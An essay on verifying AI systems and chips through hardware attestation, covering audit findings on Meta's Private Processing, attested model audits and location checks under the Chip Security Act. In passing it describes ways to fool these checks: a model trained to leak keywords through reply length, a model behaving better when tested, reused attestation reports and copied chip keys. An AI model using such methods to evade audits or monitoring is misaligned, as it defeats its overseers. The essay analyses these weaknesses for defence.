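AMD's signature shows that a genuine AMD processor measured some software, but not that the software is safe or that the processor belongs to Meta. In Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, Meta describes several further protections:

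| Protection | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Log of approved software, run by Cloudflare | The phone refuses software that is not in the log | Users rely on Cloudflare to run the log honestly |
| Log of authorised processors | Separates Meta's processors from other AMD processors | Meta decides which processors to authorise |
| Minimum patch levels built into the app | The phone refuses servers with outdated firmware | No help against flaws without a patch |
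| Anonymous routing through an outside company | Meta can't send a chosen user to a chosen server | A compromised server still exposes the users who reach it by chance |
| Revocation list that expires after 24 hours | A withdrawn item stops working quickly | Somebody has to discover the problem first |

Meta publishes a new revocation list every three hours, which is a clear improvement on common practice. The server supplies the list to the phone, so a dishonest server could present an old one, but only until the old list's signature expires a day later. By comparison, a verifier that stores Intel's lists for the usual period can be 30 days behind.

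### Could someone impersonate Meta's servers?

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them rated high severity. One of the eight was that nothing tied an attestation report to Meta's own machines. An attacker could have used any AMD processor compromised elsewhere to pose as the service (heise online, *Writing Help*).

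Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised processors in the external log, and told the auditors that this "provides sufficient protection against this issue". Hess and colleagues rated the problem as only partially resolved. Meta records a processor's identity when it first enrols the machine, so it can detect a later change. But if somebody had extracted the processor's key before then, the record would list a compromised machine. Outsiders can read the log but can't confirm where a listed processor is or who has handled it. The auditors recommended custody records for every processor and seals that show tampering. Meta said a future design would let others verify its machines cryptographically and fully resolve the problem.

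Meta's answer is reasonable if a stranger extracts a key from their own AMD server, since that processor shouldn't be on the list, but it is much weaker if the key comes from one of Meta's listed servers. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, considers the case where somebody coerces Meta into extracting such a key. Any computer with the key could then pose as Private Processing, and WhatsApp would encrypt users' messages to it. The LessWrong essay suggests that a subpoena can't obtain users' queries from a private AI cloud. This may be true of an ordinary demand for records, if the company keeps none, but an order to attack the hardware could still expose the queries.

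The white paper claims that defeating Meta's attestation method "would require collusion with our hardware vendors", and treats such collusion as out of scope. This claim is too strong, because Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from AMD's first SEV-SNP generation without AMD's help. The white paper also lists physical attackers who might present a compromised server as legitimate. Its defences against them include data centre security, encrypted memory and anonymous routing, which make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

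### Valid reports from altered systems

Attackers could have exploited several of the other serious problems without a leaked attestation key. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes configuration files that the system loaded after the hardware took its measurement. A Meta insider could have used them to run malicious code and record users' messages, and the attestation report would still have been valid. The measurement also left out the data that describes the hardware to the operating system, and an attacker could have used that data to read protected memory.

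Other checks were missing or incomplete. The app accepted the patch level the firmware reported without comparing it with AMD's certificate. Attestation reports contained no fresh random number from the phone, so an attacker who compromised one server once could have reused its report on a fake server indefinitely. The virtual machines that ran the AI models didn't verify the GPUs' reports. NCC Group's *Meta WhatsApp Message Summarization Service* describes a separate review that took 115 person-days. According to heise online, the review found unnecessary network connections that a compromised host could have used to take data out.

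Meta fixed all the problems described in Trail of Bits' article before launch. Of the 28 findings, it resolved 16 fully and four partially, and left eight minor ones open. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to how Meta built the system rather than to the basic idea of enclaves, and expects other services to make the same mistakes. An AI regulator should therefore have somebody examine everything a program loads, because a measurement of part of the system can be correct even when the rest has changed.

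Outsiders can do only some of this for WhatsApp. Meta promises to release its software to eligible researchers, but they can't yet rebuild it from source code and confirm that they get the same measurement. Meta also keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions that guide a model's answers) private. The log contains their hashes, so a researcher could tell that Meta had changed a system prompt but couldn't read the new one.

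Cohere, an AI company that sells models to businesses, lets outsiders inspect more of its system. Its *Security Model* asks customers to trust neither Cohere nor the cloud provider. The programs inside the confidential virtual machine are open source, and anyone can rebuild the machine's image and compare the measurement, though some firmware from hardware suppliers remains closed. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Intel's Trust Authority checks the attestation evidence before a customer sends any data, so Cohere doesn't check its own machines. Open code makes it easier to find a flaw in the measured program, but it doesn't protect against a report forged with a genuine key.

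### Attested audits

An AI company that sees a safety auditor's test questions can train its model to pass them, and an auditor that gets the model's weights could leak them. *Attestable Audits* proposes that both parties encrypt their material and send it to an enclave that neither controls. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the score in a signed record that includes the model's hash.

The same design covers later use of the model. Before a server accepts prompts, its enclave fetches the audit record and confirms that the model's hash matches. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, its score, the prompt and the answer. A user who receives a harmful answer could show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

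The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors:

| Measure | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Most of the delay comes from the lack of a GPU, not from the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues, who built the prototype, expect a version with protected GPUs to cut the overhead to about fivefold.

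The accuracy figures raise a different problem, because the prototype tested a compressed version of the model to fit the enclave's limited memory. The design lets a company deploy the full model and present the compressed model's score as an approximation. The enclave can prove that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A regulator should insist on testing the version that users get, especially as protected GPUs make this more practical.

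A company could run the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that someone would have to break all of them to fake a score. But each platform would hold the weights and the secret questions, so breaking any one of them could leak both. If the questions leak, the auditor has to write new ones, because later scores on the leaked ones might only show that the company had trained on them.

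### From a measurement to behaviour

Google Cloud tells customers that an attested connection lets them be confident that a server is running "an authorized workload". How useful this is depends on who authorised the program and how well they understood it. Allen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should stop at stop signs. Trusted hardware can show that the car's decision came from a particular program and camera feed, but not that the program recognises every stop sign.

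The gap is wider for AI models because nobody can read their behaviour directly from the weights. Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could train a model to give unusually long replies when a message contains certain keywords. The replies would be encrypted, but anyone watching the network could see their length and learn which requests had used the keywords. The model's hash would be in the log and every report would be valid. (Meta has left this problem open, and says the attack would be sophisticated and reveal little about unidentified users.)

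A test score provides some evidence of how a model will behave in use, but it can't rule out failures. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* used 500 prompts per test. If a model passed all 500, an auditor could be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts was below about 0.6%. At 10 million requests, that rate would still allow up to about 60,000 failures a day. The estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

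Safeguards are easier to check than behaviour. Meta records its system prompts and integrity-check thresholds as separate entries in the log. If an auditor had tested the model with those settings, a matching report would show that the server had loaded the same settings, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the safeguards work.

The privacy of prompts also depends on what the approved program does. If a user leaves web search on, the model in Private Processing can write search queries based on the prompt and send them unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass them to a search company. Meta limits this to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, doesn't link them to the user's identity, and shows them to the user. Still, up to 500 characters per prompt can leave the protected system while every attestation check passes.

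An overseer may also want to know whether other copies of the model are running elsewhere. If users' apps refuse to connect to any server that can't attest that it runs the audited model, the company can't secretly give those users a different one without forging reports or getting the new model approved. But the apps have no control over copies that the company runs for other customers, its own staff or its research. Those copies might have no safeguards, and the company doesn't need to produce a report for any of them. To find them, a regulator would have to account for the company's chips, as it would to find a hidden training run. Finding the copies could be harder, because a single server may be enough to run a model that took thousands of chips to train.

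## Verifying where AI chips are

A regulator that wants to find hidden training runs or unregistered copies of a model has to know where the chips are. The US government wants to know this too, mainly because of smuggling. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to build one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

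The estimate is uncertain because it includes undetected smuggling. Indictments and news reports have exposed more than ten schemes, which researchers have used to model the total. The total would be twice the known amount if the known schemes account for half of all smuggling, and ten times that amount if they account for a tenth.

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but manufacturing happens outside the United States, where American investigators have less reach. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them could divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, according to an expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The agency also has very limited resources,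 according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so it needs leads on where to look.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before export (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*). The original text, from Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. A revision that July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and set out three main routes:

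| Route | What happens | Whom or what the government has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Somebody periodically audits or counts the chips at the approved destination | The inspector |
| Company certification | An American company or its subsidiary periodically certifies that it can account for all its chips | The company and its records |
| Signal from the chip | A trusted server contacts the chip and estimates its distance from the reply | The software or hardware that answers |

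The second route, which news reports call "company attestation", is a statement made by people and is unrelated to remote attestation. Commerce would accept it only from a company that keeps continuous and secure control of its chips. The route could suit an American cloud provider with data centres abroad, but not a manufacturer that sells chips to a foreign reseller.

The draft also lets Commerce approve other methods. It doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or special location hardware, so the signal could come from software or firmware on existing chips.

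Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's later committee version still calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. A buyer that knows the date can prepare, for example by borrowing chips to replace the ones it has resold. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Commerce could deal with it by requiring inspections at short notice.

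### How a reply time limits distance

In the third route, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the reply. If the signal travels at speed *v*, it covers at most *v* × *t* in that time, there and back, so the distance *d* to whatever replied is limited by

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

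Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore comes from at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away.

Suppose a company has permission to export GPU 6E20 to Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from the GPU within 10 milliseconds of sending it a request. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, and a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the reply can't have come from there. It could still have come from Malaysia or much of western Indonesia.

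A cautious verifier should assume that signals travel at 300,000 km per second, not the 200,000 km per second of fibre, because a smuggler with a good enough radio link could send them through air at almost that speed. A 10-millisecond round trip then allows a distance of up to 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

When nobody is cheating, a chip usually looks farther away than it is, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. At the speed of light in fibre, each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. This matters most near a border. To show that a chip is no more than 100 km away, a server needs the reply within one millisecond. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

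An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it travel faster than light, so a smuggled chip can appear farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. Satellite coordinates reported by the chip would be weaker evidence, because its owner could falsify them.

### What the reply locates

The timing limit applies to whatever holds the chip's secret key, so it locates the chip only if the key has never left it:

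| Where GPU 6E20 is | Where its key is | Reply within 10 milliseconds? | What the verifier concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Only in the GPU | Yes | Correctly, that the GPU is in the region |
| Shenzhen | Only in the GPU | No | Correctly, that something may be wrong |
| Shenzhen | Also on a computer in Singapore | Yes | Wrongly, that the GPU is in the region |

Forwarding the random number to Shenzhen doesn't help the smuggler, because the round trip takes too long. This is an advantage over ordinary attestation, where a company can forward a challenge to a compliant machine anywhere in the world. But the verifier has to accept only 6E20's key. If it accepts any genuine key, one GPU still in Singapore could respond to the challenges meant for every smuggled one.

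The weight of a timely reply depends on how often smugglers copy keys. Let *p* be the share of chips that somebody has diverted, and *q* the probability that the smuggler left a working copy of the key behind. If every honest chip replies on time, the share of passing chips that are really somewhere else is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 5%. If *q* is 1%, only about 0.05% of the chips that pass are elsewhere, so passing is strong evidence of a chip's location. If *q* is 100%, the share is 5%, the same as before the check, so passing is no evidence at all. We can't tell from the server's clock which value of *q* is correct.

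### Location and attestation in a circle

After the TEE.fail attack, people who relied on enclaves needed a reason to believe that an attacker hadn't had physical access to a machine before they could trust its key. Chuang and colleagues observed that many appeared to have started checking that the hardware was in a secure cloud facility.

A location check based on signals needs the opposite assumption, that the key is secret. A regulator that used the two together would be reasoning in a circle. It would believe the key was secret because the machine was in a guarded building, and believe the machine was there because somebody with the key had replied quickly. A thief in the right city with a copy of the key could also reply quickly, and the regulator would then be wrong on both points.

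The blockchain networks have mostly avoided this problem because their lists of approved processors, and the Proof of Cloud registry, get location information from cloud providers or human witnesses. Signal timing would also be too imprecise for them. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The timing of a reply could not show whether a chip was in a guarded data centre or in a workshop across town where somebody was attacking it.

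An AI regulator could more easily reason in a circle, because the same GPU might report both its location and its workload. If the GPU passed the location check, the regulator might trust its workload certificates more, even though someone with a single stolen secret could have forged both the location report and the certificates.

The danger depends on which key signs the reply. A GPU's fused key is probably harder to extract than an Intel processor's, so a reply signed inside the GPU is better evidence than one signed by the server's processor, and much better than one signed by ordinary software. The July 2025 draft specifies "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms", which leaves Commerce to decide how well the key should be protected.

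### Evidence that doesn't need the key

To get out of the circle, a regulator needs evidence of the chip's location that would be just as good if the key had leaked. Several kinds exist:

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | A particular chip is present on the day | The operator moves chips before or after the visit |
| Serial-number audit | The buyer's stock matches the manufacturer's list | Somebody moves the labels |
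| Sales and customs records | Who bought the chips and where they went next | False paperwork or missing records |
| Hidden tracker in a shipment | The route of that shipment | Somebody finds the tracker and removes it |

Defendants in one US smuggling case allegedly tried to deceive inspectors by putting dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who only read serial numbers could have missed the deception.

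An inspector should therefore also have the chip sign a random number on the spot, which a dummy server with a borrowed label can't do without the key. If the smuggler has copied the key, the inspector could also run a heavy computation that the server can't finish in time without a working GPU.

Sales records can reveal chips that no inspector could visit. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Kondi works for C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a state-owned Chinese institute that awarded a contract for four A100 GPUs, a model under US export restrictions since October 2022. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

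A contract like this is evidence of smuggling whether or not anybody has copied a key. It is less useful for finding a particular chip, because a tender may name the chip model without a serial number, and the supplier may not have delivered the chip.

US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers don't depend on the chip's own key, but they can follow a shipment only until someone finds them.

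Inspections can also measure how reliable the signals are. Suppose inspectors pick 300 chips at random from those that passed the timing check and find every one in place. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passing chips are elsewhere, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. This gives the regulator an independent estimate of the harm from copied keys, though only for the day of the inspections.

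### CSET's comparison of costs

CSET's October 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, considers cost and reaches a similar combination of methods. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner. The researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation, judging whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

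Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, which time a signal, met all four criteria. Every other method, including satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, failed the security criterion. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets the criteria.

In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This strongly supports using pings for routine enforcement, since a server can contact thousands of chips for much less than it costs to send people abroad.

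But the scenarios presumably didn't include widespread key theft. If smugglers left behind a copy of every diverted chip's key, the timing check would find none of those chips, however much was spent on it, while an inspector would still find some empty racks. CSET's *Export Controls* page recommends supplementing the signals with a few physical inspections, which would reduce this risk.

Feldgoise says that location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much they would deter it. Voltgrid News, citing another outlet's summary of CSET's findings, reports that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

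Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Somebody in China could also rent the GPU over the internet. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats location, user and use as three separate things to verify. I think location is still worth checking, because a chip in the wrong country should be investigated, but it isn't enough on its own.

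### Nvidia's software and the industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on an MIT Technology Review report.

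Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia H100s, so "untested" is too strong. But a demonstration can succeed without anyone trying to cheat, so the association could fairly say that the method had not faced real smugglers.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately taken a different view. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, so the account depends on Foster's memory.

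Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account more plausible. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, and that Nvidia staff will continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

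EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from communication delays and from data the servers report about themselves. The delays put a physical upper limit on how far away a server can be, but a dishonest operator might be able to falsify the servers' data.

Fleet Intelligence also relies on attestation, which Nvidia supports for this purpose only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, according to Voltgrid News. It presumably provides weaker evidence about older chips such as the H100, and many of the chips that smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025 were probably older ones.

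Coverage is still small. Even if all 100,000 GPUs are frontier chips, they are only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, including other companies' chips. Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement starts, which models it covers, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The requirement also depends on customers admitting that they have the chips. A smuggler who buys through a shell company and never installs the software will not appear in Nvidia's data, unless Nvidia compares that data with its sales records and asks about the missing chips.

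### From committee to the defence bill

The Chip Security Act gained urgency in March 2026, when US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*). A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). wtfvote.us lists the vote as 42 to 0 (*Chip Security Act*).

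In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures now have a good chance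 of becoming law.

If the final version keeps the committee's deadlines and takes effect this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require security mechanisms on exported chips. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act passes. The committee version also requires companies to report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still in an acceptable place, but gives them reasonable time to make repairs first. Without that time, reports of innocent failures could overwhelm BIS. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline on a given day, BIS would receive 1,000 reports.

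Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. The licence would be verified before a GPU could connect. A failed check could then stop a chip from working instead of only alerting an investigator, so errors would harm honest owners much more.

### Bulk smuggling and the last thousand chips

Feldgoise describes the aim of export enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, and says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible. Enforcement therefore doesn't need to locate every chip. A few leaked keys would do it little harm, provided each chip has its own key and the verifier checks which key signed the reply.

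Suppose a reseller receives 10,000 chips for Singapore and sends 1,000 of them to China, after copying the keys of ten of those 1,000. The other 990 would fail the timing check, giving investigators an obvious reason to visit. Inspectors could also catch the reseller without the timing check, by picking 50 of the 10,000 chips at random and checking that they were there. The chance that at least one was missing would be 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. If only one of the 10,000 chips were missing, the same inspection would have a 0.5% chance of detecting the loss.

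Leaked keys become a serious problem for enforcement if smugglers can extract them cheaply in bulk. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers took more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,500 per chip. If extracting a key cost $1,000, it would add less than 3% to the price of a chip, which most smugglers could afford. If it cost $50,000, or usually destroyed the chip, copying keys would rarely be worthwhile. Nobody has published a price for extracting the fused key from a current Nvidia GPU, so it is unclear how well location checks would work against professional smugglers.

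Verifying a treaty that limited training would require finding a much larger share of chips than enforcing export controls does. Export officials could reasonably call a system that found 99% of 450,000 smuggled chips a great success, but the remaining 4,500, if they performed like H100s, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in under a week. A state hiding those chips could also spend far more on each key than a smuggler could, and could keep inspectors out of the building unless the treaty gave them a right to enter.
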